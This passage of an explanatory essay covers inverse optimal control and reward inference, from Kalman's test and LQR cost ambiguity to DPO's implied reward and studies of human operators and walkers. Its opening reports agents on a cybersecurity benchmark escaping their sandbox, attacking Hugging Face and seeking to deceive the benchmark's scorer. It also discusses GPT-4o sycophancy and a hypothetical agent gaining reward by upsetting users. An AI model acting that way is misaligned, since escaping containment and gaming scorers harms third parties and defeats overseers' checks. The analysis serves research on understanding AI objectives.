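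Gradual release partly makes up for the missing simulator by testing the model on real people, and it produces far more data than a flight programme. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a test on 1 per cent of them would reach 5 million. If none of about 23,000 randomly chosen conversations contained a particular harm, testers could be 90 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than one in 10,000. But such harm can be harder to recognise than a crash, because a user who has just received flattering and reckless advice may press thumbs-up.

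The length of each release stage matters as well as the number of users. OpenAI needed two days of monitoring after the full release before the problem was clear, and some effects of sycophancy, such as emotional reliance, could take much longer to appear. Slower steps would have exposed fewer people. However, OpenAI could restore the old model in about 24 hours, whereas an aircraft developer cannot undo a crash.

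Rollback offers less protection when an agent can act on other people's systems, and even a test can then do damage. Faisal describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

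## When is a behaviour optimal for some cost?

In every case so far, someone wrote or fitted the objective first and the behaviour followed from it. But an observer may have only the behaviour, such as the gains of an old autopilot or the answers of a language model, and want to know what objective would explain it. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and the limits on the system, and found methods for recovering the cost functions that lead to that policy in some simple cases. A year later, Kalman posed the inverse problem for optimal control, which is to find every cost for which a given control law is optimal.

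*The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator* (Yokoyama, 1969) gives practical reasons to study when a behaviour is optimal for some cost. Knowing this separates control laws that are optimal in some sense from those that are not, and it helps people understand observed behaviour that they assume to be optimal. Inferring which cost a controller minimises requires that at least one such cost exists.

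### Kalman's test

Kalman solved the problem for linear plants with constant coefficients and one input. The controller measures every state and applies a constant law u = -Kx that stabilises the plant. The candidate costs are integrals of x'Qx + ru², where r is positive, x'Qx is never negative, and there are no products of state and input. In Yokoyama's statement of the conditions, the input must also be able to steer every part of the state, and every motion of the plant must affect the cost.

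Under these conditions, the law is optimal for one of the candidate costs exactly when

|1 + L(jw)| ≥ 1 at every frequency w

where L is again the response around the loop. This is the inequality that gives LQR its margins. Every optimal law satisfies it, and Kalman's theorem adds the converse.

The converse holds because we can construct a cost for any law that passes the test. For such a law, |1 + L|² - 1 is never negative. Multiplying it by the squared magnitude of the plant's characteristic polynomial gives a non-negative polynomial in w², which must equal |m(jw)|² for some polynomial m. Since the input can steer the whole state, some weighted sum of the states, c'x, responds to the input with m as its numerator. The optimal law for the cost r(c'x)² + ru² then has the same |1 + L| at every frequency as the original law. Only one stabilising law has that property, so the two laws are the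 same.

### The test on the cart

For the cart with u = -k1 p - k2 v, the loop response is

L(jw) = -(k1 + jw k2) / w²

Substituting this into Kalman's inequality and multiplying out leaves

k1² + (k2² - 2 k1) w² ≥ 0

At high frequencies the second term dominates, so the condition holds at every frequency only if

k2² ≥ 2 k1

Engineers use the damping ratio to describe how quickly an oscillation dies away. For the cart, this ratio is k2 / (2 sqrt(k1)). A cart released from rest does not overshoot if the ratio is 1 or more, and it oscillates for ever if the ratio is zero. Kalman's condition requires a ratio of at least 0.707, which limits the overshoot from rest to about 4 per cent. A cart that overshoots by more than this from rest does not minimise any cost of the allowed kind.

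Solving the cart's Riccati equations backwards gives the same answer, along with the weights:

q1 = r k1²

q2 = r (k2² - 2 k1)

For the gains from Bryson's rule, 20 and 7.48, these formulas give q1/r = 400 and q2/r = 16, the ratios that produced the gains. For k1 = k2 = 1, with r = 1, they give q1 = 1 and q2 = -1. Adding a product of position and speed to the cost leaves both formulas unchanged, so q2 is still -1.

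The gains of 1 and 1 give a damping ratio of 0.5 and an overshoot of 16 per cent. This isn't necessarily a bad controller. It stays stable however much stronger or weaker the motor is than expected, and its phase margin of 52 degrees is well above the 30 degrees typically required for the Space Launch System. An engineer might have chosen it because it needs less braking force. It fails Kalman's test only because no non-negative weights on position, speed and effort would produce it.

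The same law is optimal for some cost if negative weights are allowed. Among all inputs that bring the cart to rest at its target, u = -p - v minimises the integral of p² - v² + u². The -v² term lowers the cost when the cart moves fast, which few engineers would want. Yokoyama criticises an earlier study by Suga for admitting costs that can go negative, because designers normally use the state's part of the cost to penalise errors.

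### Several inputs

Jameson and Kreindler extended the analysis to several inputs in 1973. An optimal law has K = R^-1 B'P, and multiplying by R on the left and B on the right gives

RKB = B'PB

The right-hand side is symmetric, so RKB must be symmetric. If R is the identity matrix, a push from input 1 must change the command to input 2 exactly as much as a push from input 2 changes the command to input 1. With one input, RKB is a single number, so the condition always holds.

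The two-input controller that a small leak could destabilise fails this test. There K is the identity matrix and B has rows (1, 50) and (0, 1). If R has rows (r1, s) and (s, r2), the off-diagonal entries of RKB are 50 r1 + s and s. These are equal only if r1 is zero, which would put no penalty on the first input. R must penalise every input, so no choice of Q and R can produce that controller.

Symmetry is not enough to make a law optimal. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) points out that Jameson and Kreindler's conditions for recovering P do not guarantee a constant, non-negative Q. For example, the cart with gains of 1 and 1 satisfies the symmetry condition trivially but still needs a negative weight.

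### Products of state and input

All these restrictions disappear if the cost may contain products of state and input. *Optimality of linear control systems* (Kreindler and Jameson, 1972) shows that every linear law that responds only to the present state is then optimal for some quadratic cost. If the cost may also include the input's rates of change, the result also covers sufficiently smooth linear controllers with internal memory, such as those that use a Kalman filter.

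For a law that stabilises the plant, one such cost is easy to find:

(u + Kx)'R(u + Kx)

The cost |u + Kx|² is never negative, and it is zero when u = -Kx. Multiplying it out gives terms that include products of state and input. This cost only restates the control law, since it penalises any departure from what the controller already does.

One might hope to exclude such empty costs by requiring the cost to be positive whenever the state or input is not zero. Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, prove that this excludes no stabilising law. For the cart with gains of 1 and 1, one suitable cost is the integral of

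2p² + v² + 2u² + pv + 3pu + 2vu

Adding the rate of change of 1.5p² + pv + v² turns this expression into 2(u + p + v)². The added term integrates to a fixed amount for any input that brings the cart to rest at its target, so the best input is again u = -p - v. The original expression doesn't look artificial, and someone who saw only its six coefficients might try to interpret them as preferences.

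A control law can minimise a cost and still be unstable. Zanon and Bemporad give the example of a plant whose state shrinks by 10 per cent per step if left alone, and a law that makes it grow by 10 per cent instead. Under this law, a cost that penalises only departures from it stays at zero while the state grows without bound. If the state must also converge to zero, the optimal law is different and shrinks the state by about 9 per cent per step.

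Engineers can use costs constructed in this way to add constraints to an existing controller. Suppose a plant has a well-tuned linear controller, and its operators want to add limits on the valves. Zanon and Bemporad compute a cost for which the existing control law is optimal and give it to an MPC controller, which then behaves exactly like the old one until a limit becomes active. They can compute this cost without knowing why the original designer chose the controller's gains. Many costs would work, so they choose one that avoids numerical errors in the optimiser.

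How much "optimal for some cost" restricts a law therefore depends on which costs are allowed. For the cart, if the cost includes only position and effort, an optimal law must have k2² = 2 k1. Allowing a non-negative weight on speed as well makes every law with k2² of at least 2 k1 optimal for some cost. Also allowing products of the state and the input extends this to every stabilising law.

### The reward implied by a language model

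For language models, the usual KL-regularised objective already allows every policy. The best policy for a score s(y) is ref(y) × exp(s(y)/beta) / Z. Now take any policy π, however it came about, and define the reward for each answer to a given prompt as

s(y) = beta × log(π(y)/ref(y)) + c

where c is any number that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Then

ref(y) × exp(s(y)/beta) = π(y) × exp(c/beta)

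Z = exp(c/beta)

Summing the line above Z over all answers gives the value of Z, since the probabilities π(y) sum to one. Dividing by Z leaves π(y), so π is the best policy for this reward. The only condition is that π and the reference model give positive probability to the same answers, because otherwise the logarithm is not finite. Language models normally meet this condition, since they give every token a positive probability.

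Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use this to train a language model without a separate reward model. The constant c cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the training loss for one comparison becomes minus the logarithm of

1 / (1 + e^-(beta × (a1 - a2)))

where a1 is log(π/ref) for the preferred answer and a2 is the same quantity for the other. Developers adjust the language model to reduce this loss directly on the recorded comparisons. At the start, π equals the reference model and the formula gives each answer an even chance. If beta is 0.1 and training doubles the preferred answer's probability while halving the other's, the predicted chance rises to only 53 per cent.

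As in training a reward model, a comparison has a stronger effect when the implied reward ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward can be written in this form after adding a constant for each prompt, so the method loses no generality.

They compared the method, known as DPO, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, and PPO's 57 per cent. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58 per cent of the time. The largest models tested had only 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. But removing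 the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation.

Rafailov's paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. The probabilities of the language model and the reference model do define a reward, but this is not evidence that the language model has that reward as a goal. The reference model is optimal for a reward of zero on every answer. In the earlier example with a dull, a good and a harmful answer, one policy raised the harmful answer's probability from 0.1 per cent to 5 per cent and scaled the others down. With beta = 1, that policy is exactly optimal for a reward of 3.91 for the harmful answer and -0.05 for each of the others. The formula gives the same rewards whether training taught the model to prefer harm, a bug corrupted its parameters, or a programmer typed the three probabilities into a table.

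The implied reward has the same weakness as the cost (u + Kx)'R(u + Kx). Calculating an answer's reward requires already knowing how likely the policy is to give that answer, so a prediction about the policy based on the reward cannot be wrong. The reward also gives no information about the next prompt, because the formula would fit any probabilities the policy had there.

### Simple and predictive rewards

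A defender of inferred rewards can accept all this and still argue that some rewards explain behaviour much better than others. A reward is informative if it is far simpler than the behaviour it explains, or if it correctly predicts behaviour in new conditions.

Suppose the cart has a mass of 1 kilogram and gains of 1 and 1.41, and its input is now a force. This law minimises both p² + u² and (u + p + 1.41v)². If the mass rises to 4 kilograms, the optimal gains for the first cost become 1 and 2.83, which keep the overshoot at 4 per cent. Under the second cost the gains stay the same, and the overshoot rises to about 30 per cent. If the engineer retunes the heavier cart to gains of 1 and 2.83, that is evidence for p² + u², because retuning could have produced other gains.

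Researchers could look for similar evidence in a language model. Suppose that, over thousands of prompts, the implied reward of an answer was close to 0.5 points per compliment to the user minus 0.2 per correction. Most policies would not fit a formula that summarises thousands of probabilities with two numbers. If this formula also held for prompts on subjects that the researchers had not used to find it, they would have good reason to believe that training had favoured flattery.

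The implied reward can also be tested against people's choices on new pairs of answers. A good result shows that training captured what people prefer, which is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show what the model is trying to achieve. Even the formula for compliments doesn't settle whether the model is trying to please the user or has only acquired a habit of giving compliments. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing the model with users who say they dislike compliments, much as a heavier cart distinguishes the two costs.

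## Which costs fit the same behaviour?

More than one cost can explain the same behaviour. Researchers call a cost or reward identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, up to a stated set of changes. For an LQR cost, the most familiar such change is multiplying all the weights by the same positive number.

An observer who knows r, and knows that the cart's cost contains only p², v² and u², can use the Riccati equations to calculate q1 and q2 from the gains, as before. With r = 0.25 and gains of 20 and 7.48, the only weights that fit are q1 = 100 and q2 = 4, which are the weights from Bryson's rule.

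### A term that changes no gain

The observer may be wrong to assume that the cost has no product of position and speed. Suppose it also contains the term

2 q12 p v

The cart's position changes at the rate v, so this term is the rate of change of q12 p². For any input that brings the cart to rest at its target, the term integrates to -q12 p(0)², where p(0) is the cart's starting position. The controller can't affect this value, so the best controller stays the same.

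The state's part of the cost must not be negative, so q12² can be at most q1 q2. With weights of 100 and 4, every q12 from -20 to 20 therefore fits. The two extremes give the same gains, even though they describe almost opposite goals. At q12 = 20, the state's part of the cost is (10p + 2v)², which is zero when a cart 1 metre from its target approaches it at 5 metres per second. At q12 = -20, it is (10p - 2v)², which is zero when the same cart moves away at that speed.

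Jameson and Kreindler's 1973 analysis covers the general case. An optimal law satisfies RK = B'P, so K and R determine B'P, but P can still change by any symmetric matrix Y with B'Y = 0. To keep the Riccati equation true, Q must then change by -(A'Y + YA). On the cart, only the squared-position entry of Y can be nonzero, and the resulting change in Q is the q12 term. Larger plants usually leave more freedom. With ten states and two independent inputs, Q has 55 separate entries and can change in 36 independent ways without changing the gains. If the inputs push every state directly and independently, Y must be zero and Q is unique.

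In machine learning, the equivalent of the q12 term is shaping. An agent in state s takes an action, moves to a new state s' and receives a reward, and a discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding

γ Φ(s') - Φ(s)

to every reward preserves the optimal policies, for any function Φ of the state. They called Φ a potential. Along any path, each potential cancels against the one from the next step, and only the potential at the start remains. The cart's potential is q12 p².

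### The same weights on another plant

The ambiguity does no harm while the engineer works with the same cart. But suppose the engineer infers a cost from the cart and uses it to design a controller for a plant whose position drifts back towards the target by itself:

dp/dt = v - p

dv/dt = u

The rate of change of q12 p² is now 2 q12 p (v - p), so

2 q12 p v = rate of change of q12 p² + 2 q12 p²

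The rate of change still integrates to a constant, but the last term adds 2 q12 to q1, so costs that gave the same gains on the cart now give different gains.

| q12 | Gains on the cart | q1 in effect on the new plant | Gains on the new plant | First push at 0.1 m (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -20 | 20 and 7.48 | 60 | 10 and 6 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 20 and 7.48 | 100 | 13.8 and 6.6 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 20 and 7.48 | 140 | 16.9 and 7.1 | 1.7 |

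No amount of data from the cart would let the engineer determine which row to use. Leaving the product out of the cost means assuming q12 = 0, so it doesn't avoid the problem.

The shaping term would have been harmless on the new plant if the engineer had recorded it as "the rate of change of q12 p²". Recording it as 2 q12 p v causes trouble because the two expressions are equal only when dp/dt = v. This condition holds on the cart, so nobody can distinguish them there.

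If someone designed both controllers for the same cost, we could identify that cost by observing both plants. Gains of 10 and 6 on the new plant, together with the cart's gains, are possible only if q12 = -20.

### Deadlines and long runs

*Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (Zhang and Ringh, 2023) gives an exact condition for when Q is ambiguous. It covers controllers that work in discrete time steps and minimise their average cost over an unlimited run. Zhang and Ringh set R to the identity matrix and assume that the observer knows A and B, A is invertible, the inputs can steer the whole state without redundancy, and every motion affects the cost. More than one Q then fits the same behaviour exactly when P can change without changing B'P, while P and the corresponding Q stay non-negative.

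Their example amounts to a cart in discrete time, where each step adds the speed to the position and the input to the speed. The cost p² + u² gives the same controller as

p² + α(2pv + v²) + u²

for every α between 0 and 1, because 2pv + v² is the amount by which p² grows in one step. Zhang and Ringh can still estimate the gain consistently. As the number of recorded runs grows, their estimate approaches the true gain, despite noise in the plant and in the measurements. Someone who only wants to imitate the controller on the same plant needs nothing more.

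The ambiguity can disappear when a task has a fixed end. Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018), in *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, prove that Q is then unique. They again require R to be the identity, A to be invertible, and the inputs to steer the whole state without redundancy. The task must also last at least n + 2 time points, where n is the number of state variables, and the cost must not include a term for the final state.

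The proof uses how the gains change as the deadline approaches. On the discrete cart, an input takes one step to change the speed and two to change the position, so the second-to-last input comes too late to affect any position included in the cost. A controller that minimises p² + u² therefore sets that input to zero. With α = 0.5, the cost also depends on speed, and the controller applies u = -(p + 2v)/3.

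The assumption about the final state is essential. Over a fixed number of steps, the α terms add up to α times the final squared position, minus α times the initial one. A controller that minimises p² + u² plus a penalty of α p² on the final position therefore behaves exactly like one with the α terms and no final penalty. An observer who doesn't know about the final penalty will infer the wrong Q. The observer also has to watch the end of the task, because the controllers for different values of α have nearly the same gains long before then.

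The recorded runs must also be varied enough. If the cart starts at rest on its target, it stays there under each of these costs. Zhang and colleagues give a rank condition on the recorded states that guarantees a unique Q.

Later results relax some of these conditions. In *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems*, Zhang and Ringh (2022) allow negative weights, like the one needed to explain the cart with gains of 1 and 1. They prove that the cost is unique if R is the identity, the final state has the same weights as earlier states, the longest task lasts at least n + 1 time points, and the starting states lie in every direction.

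Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States*, treat both R and the target as unknown. Their method recovers Q and R up to a common scale if the observer knows the horizon and it is at least 2n. The method also requires varied runs, at least three for a cart, and a technical condition on the weights and the plant. It recovers the target only in directions that Q penalises. For instance, if a cart's cost put no weight on speed, an observer could not work out a target speed from any recording.

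All these theorems require the observer to know the plant. *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) studies large populations in which each agent responds to the population's average state. If an agent's strength doubles and its effort weight quadruples, it moves exactly as before, so an observer who sees only the movement cannot separate strength from dislike of effort. Even when the observer knows the dynamics, different costs can produce the same movements. Under a rank condition, the observer can recover the controls for starting conditions already observed, but needs to know more about the costs to predict the controls for new ones.

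### Rewards now and rewards later

In 2000, Ng and Russell studied agents that choose among a finite number of actions and always take the best one. Such behaviour reveals very little about the agent's reward, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour. From the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell chose the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives, though it may not be the agent's own. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the criticism that methods that choose a reward this way require the demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed margin.

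The cart's controller also does only one thing in each state, but it can push with any amount of force. If we know the cost is quadratic, the exact size of each push shows how the cost trades error against effort. When an agent chooses from a finite list of actions, we learn more if it sometimes takes a worse action, because how often it does so shows how much worse that action is.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analyse agents of this kind. Their objective adds a bonus, with weight λ, for spreading probability over several actions, so the best policy π gives every action a positive probability. For any such policy and any function v of the state, they prove that exactly one reward makes π optimal and v its value, the total that the agent expects from that state onwards:

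f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) - γ × (expected v at the next state)

The observer can therefore choose v freely. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 unknown rewards. The policy determines only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one, so the ten values of v remain free.

This ambiguity arises because a choice combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows. Suppose an agent with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 chooses action A over action B 94 per cent of the time. This corresponds to a lead of 2.8 points for A. Let d be A's lead in immediate reward and D its lead in a single payment one step later, so that

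d + 0.9 D = 2.8

Perhaps A is better in itself, with d = 2.8 and D = 0. Or perhaps it is unpleasant but leads somewhere better, with d = -0.8 and D = 4. Now suppose that a less patient agent, with the same rewards and γ = 0.5, chooses A 88 per cent of the time. That is a lead of 2 points, so

d + 0.5 D = 2

Together the two equations give d = 1 and D = 2.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two agents have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities, their policies determine the reward up to a constant, provided the two environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if two potentials, one for each environment and not both trivial, can produce the same shaped reward.

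Environments that barely differ may meet the condition but magnify measurement errors. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.1 in one agent's measured lead changes D by 0.25. With factors of 0.9 and 0.85, the same error changes D by 2, which is as large as the true value of D.

Some purposes don't require the exact reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) continues the study of experts who share a reward but act in different environments. The 2026 review reports a proof that linearly independent transition matrices across environments guarantee transfer even when the reward is not fully identified.

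*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends these results to continuous states and actions, where the ambiguity remains. With the dynamics and starting distribution fixed, two rewards give the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by shaping and by changes to situations and actions that never occur. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two normalisations, one from econometrics and one from machine learning, that select a single reward. Economists often set the reward of one action, such as doing nothing, to zero in every state. This is an assumption, like setting q12 to zero, and it cannot be tested using behaviour from one environment.

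*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) instead aims for any reward that leads to approximately the same best responses as the true reward. Even this weaker goal may be impossible to reach when the learner sees only one fixed pair of policies.

### What different observations leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what an observer could learn about a reward from unlimited data of various kinds. The rewards it considers can depend on the state, the action and the next state.

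| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| A noisy agent's choice probabilities in every state | Shaping, and redistribution between outcomes of the same action |
| Recordings of the noisy agent | The same changes, plus any change to rewards for transitions it cannot reach |
| The exact total reward of every possible episode | Shaping with a potential of zero at the start, and changes to rewards for transitions that cannot be reached |

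As an example of redistribution, suppose an action leads to a green room or a red room with equal probability. Adding 10 to the reward for arriving in the green room and subtracting 10 for the red one leaves the action's average reward unchanged. The agent can't choose the room, so its behaviour doesn't change either. But if the action leads to the green room 90 per cent of the time in a new environment, the same adjustment raises its average reward by 8.

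A suitably larger or smaller adjustment would have produced any other difference. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. For every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, and for any chosen average reward, some reward function fits the old data and gives that average in the new environment. This requires rewards that can vary with the outcome. If rewards depend only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible, but the q12 example shows that a reward can still fail to transfer.

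Within one environment, most of this ambiguity is harmless. Every reward that fits the noisy agent's choice probabilities has the same optimal policies, so a developer who wants only a good policy for that environment can use any of these rewards. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of data leaves fewer possible rewards if each rules out some that the other allows. They suggest collecting data from several environments, because most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities within a single one.

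### Inferring rewards from text

In single-turn text, the observer knows the dynamics and each token has only one possible outcome, so there is nothing to redistribute.

Shaping is still possible. We can subtract any number from the reward of the token that completes a particular opening and add it to the reward of every token that could come next. If an answer that begins with "No" has a total reward of 2, that word could contribute all of it, or it could equally contribute -8 and the rest of the answer 10. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) takes each token's contribution to be beta times the logarithm of π/ref. This may be useful in training, but it is one of many divisions that fit the same behaviour.

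The total reward for a complete answer is much better determined than the individual token rewards. *2D-DPO* (2024) adds up the token rewards of an optimal policy and finds that the intermediate values cancel, leaving the implied reward of the whole answer plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Someone who knows beta, the policy and the reference model can therefore compare the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, but not of answers to different prompts. A second model trained to the optimum with a different beta would not make that comparison possible, because it would give the same reward differences as the first.

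The unknown constants matter if someone uses the inferred reward for whole conversations. Suppose an observer infers a reward from single answers to calm and upset users. Adding 5 points to every answer to an upset user fits the data equally well, because the model had no control over which users it answered. But an agent trained on the total reward over a conversation could gain 5 points by upsetting a calm user in its first reply. The q12 term similarly became a real penalty on position on the new plant.

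Researchers can vary the starting state more easily with a language model than with most machines, because they can write any prompt. If they have access to the model's probabilities, they don't need to estimate them from samples. But a linear controller's response to a few starting states determines its response to all the others, and this isn't true of a language model's response to prompts. It would help if the reward had a simple form, like the earlier formula for compliments and corrections, which has only two weights to estimate.

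Several environments are harder to arrange for language models. Appending a token works the same way everywhere, so single-turn text offers only one plant. Researchers can change an agent's environment, for instance by making a tool slower or less reliable, but the theorem for two environments assumes that behaviour is optimal in each, and a trained model may keep behaving as it did before the change. If someone moved the cart's controller to the drifting plant without changing its gains, an observer who assumed it was optimal there would calculate q12 as about 42, which is outside the range from -20 to 20. No allowed cost would then make the controller optimal in both plants. With two environments, an observer can at least detect this contradiction.

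A single environment provides no such check, because every policy is optimal for some reward. *From r to Q* (2024) proves that this also holds for token-level rewards. So we cannot tell from the model's probabilities whether training stopped before reaching the best policy for the developers' reward.

*Learning from Failures* (2025) says that methods for inferring a language model's reward inherit the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning when they treat all preference pairs equally. It proposes building failures into the objective and reports sharper and more stable reconstructions of the reward. Concentrating on difficult cases may well help choose between rewards that predict the data differently, but it cannot separate rewards whose predictions are identical, such as those that differ only by shaping.

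Text written by people meets far fewer of the conditions. Cao and colleagues estimate a policy by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state, but a passage of more than a few words may occur only once in a collection of text. An observer sees what the writer chose but not the probabilities of the alternatives, and cannot return the writer to the same sentence and state of mind to see what else they might have written.

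The dynamics are also uncertain if the writer cares about the reader's response, because the plant then includes the reader. Someone who writes a polite complaint may value politeness, or may expect it to get a refund sooner. A letter from the same person to a company that ignores polite letters would help distinguish these explanations, much as changing the discount factor separated d from D. But this works only if the writer knows how the company behaves and chooses well given that knowledge.

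## When the observed agent is imperfect or misunderstood

To infer a cost from behaviour, an observer must assume how the two are linked. The usual assumption is that the agent knows how the plant works and picks the best input for its cost, perhaps with some random errors. This assumption fails for people who misjudge their own strength and for a language model whose training stopped early. The observer may then find a cost that fits the behaviour perfectly but differs from the agent's actual cost.

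### An operator with a false belief

Suppose an operator controls the earlier reactor, dx/dt = x + u, by hand and wants to minimise q x² + r u² with q/r = 1. Like the engineer with the wrong model of the cooling, the operator believes that it is b times as strong as it really is, and so chooses the gain

K = (1 + sqrt(1 + b²)) / b

An observer who assumes that the operator knows the true strength works backwards and infers

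q/r = K² - 2K

| Believed strength b | Operator's gain | Inferred q/r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.851 | 2.43 |
| 1 | 2.414 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 2.135 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1.618 | -0.62 |

An operator who overestimates the strength of the cooling by 20 per cent cools too gently, with a gain of 2.135. The observer concludes that the operator's concern for temperature is less than a third of its true level, and has no sign of the error. If the overestimate is more than a third, the gain falls below 2. No non-negative weight on temperature can explain such a gain, so the observer can at least tell that some assumption is wrong.

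How much the mistake matters depends on what the observer does next. Copying the gain of 2.135 on the same reactor raises the operator's real cost to only 1.4 per cent above the minimum. The mistake matters more if the observer uses the inferred ratio to design a controller for a reactor whose temperature does not change by itself, so that dx/dt = u. The best gain for that reactor is the square root of q/r, so the inferred ratio gives a gain of 0.54 instead of 1, and the cost is 20 per cent above the minimum.

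### Human operators and walkers

Researchers applied inverse optimal control to people almost as soon as Kalman published the theory. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a study for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) took equations that others had fitted to people in tracking tasks, where a person moves a control to cancel an error on a display. They computed the quadratic weights that would make each equation optimal, setting the weight on control to 1 and leaving out products of state variables. They also ignored the person's reaction delay because they assumed it was not part of any attempt to track well.

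Some of the weights were negative, including the weight on the third state variable in all eight results of one set. A negative weight would mean that the person wanted a larger error, which few people would. Obermayer and Muckler suspected the equations instead, because those that gave negative weights included no response to some of the state variables. In one case, adding a moderate response to a missing variable removed the problem. The cart example also produces a negative weight if an observer misses the response to speed, because recording k2 as zero gives a speed weight of q2 = -2 r k1. Obermayer and Muckler also considered that people might minimise something other than squares, such as the absolute error. The data could not show which explanation was right, since most conditions had only one subject and the vague instructions may have left each person pursuing a different goal.

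Later studies turned to walking. Mombaur and colleagues (2010) wrote the cost of a walking path as a weighted sum of candidate terms. Papadopoulos, Bascetta and Ferretti (2015) explain in *Generation of human walking paths* that the method guesses the weights, computes the best path for them, compares it with the path a person took, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. This takes a lot of computing because every guess requires solving a complete optimal control problem.

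Papadopoulos and colleagues used a faster method that treats the recorded path as exact and the walker as only roughly optimal. It solves a simple least-squares problem to find the weights that come closest to satisfying the equations for an optimal path. They recorded seven people, each walking to 144 combinations of position and direction, and compared several costs by how closely the predicted paths matched the roughly one thousand real ones. Their own costs gave the closest match. This is useful for a robot that has to predict where someone is heading, but it doesn't show that walkers minimise those costs.

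The fast approach is also weak when measurements are noisy. Zhang and Ringh cite a 2018 proof by Aswani, Shen and Siddiq that methods of this type are not statistically consistent, so more data need not bring the estimate closer to the truth. In the reactor example, suppose the operator has correct beliefs and a gain of 2.414, but the observer's thermometer adds random errors with a tenth of the variance of the real temperature. The readings then vary more than the temperature the operator responds to, so a least-squares fit gives a gain of 2.414/1.1, or 2.19. The observer therefore infers a ratio of 0.43 instead of 1, and a longer recording would not correct the error.

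*Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem* corrects for such errors and guarantees consistency for certain linear systems if the noise averages to zero. *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* tests whether the data determine the weights reliably by examining the least-squares matrix at several noise levels. *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet, 2025) describes the choice between fast methods that are sensitive to noise and slow ones like Mombaur's.

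### Good predictions from the wrong cost

Researchers cannot check the weights they infer from a real walker, because nobody knows its true cost function. In *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*, Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2021) therefore simulated a walker with two legs and a torso that minimised a cost function they had chosen, with terms for hip torque, knee torque and the rate at which the torques changed. They tried to recover the weights from a single step, using a method that repeatedly proposes weights and computes the resulting gait. With a perfect model and perfect data, the average error in the weights was below 1 per cent.

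The researchers repeated the test with four kinds of error. They added noise equal to 5 per cent of each signal's range, made each leg segment in the observer's model 10 per cent too heavy, and set the model's walking speed 10 per cent too high. They also gave the observer three candidate terms, for torso angle, step length and foot height, that the walker's cost did not contain.

Noise caused the largest error in the predicted movement but the smallest error in the weights. With the extra terms, the predicted movement was about as good as under ideal conditions, with an error roughly a tenth of that in the other three tests, but the weights were the worst of all. A researcher who judged these results by the predicted movement would therefore have trusted the test with the least accurate weights. When the true weights were equal, the method reached nearly correct weights during its search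 but rejected them because a cost function that included torso angle and foot height matched the movement slightly better.

Researchers who study real people choose the candidate terms themselves, so they always risk this error. Miller, Bonnet and Jovanovic (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, point out that earlier methods assume the true cost is a combination of the chosen terms, and propose a test of whether a set of terms is consistent with the data. Such a test can reject a set that is too small, but it would have accepted Rebula's larger set, which contained the true cost. Rebula and colleagues add that an observer may mistake a requirement for a preference. If a walker lifts each foot high because of an obstacle that the model leaves out, the method may infer that the walker prefers high steps.

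A model fitted to the average of several people can also predict that average well without reflecting any one person's cost function. Maroger (2021) recorded ten healthy people, and the fitted model approximated their average path accurately despite great variability between them. To see how an average can mislead, suppose two reactor operators have ratios of 3 and 15, which give gains of 3 and 5. The average gain of 4 corresponds to a ratio of 8, which is neither operator's ratio nor the average of the two ratios.

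### Preferences or irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even with better models of human error, an observer can never tell from behaviour alone which correction for false beliefs and other biases is right.

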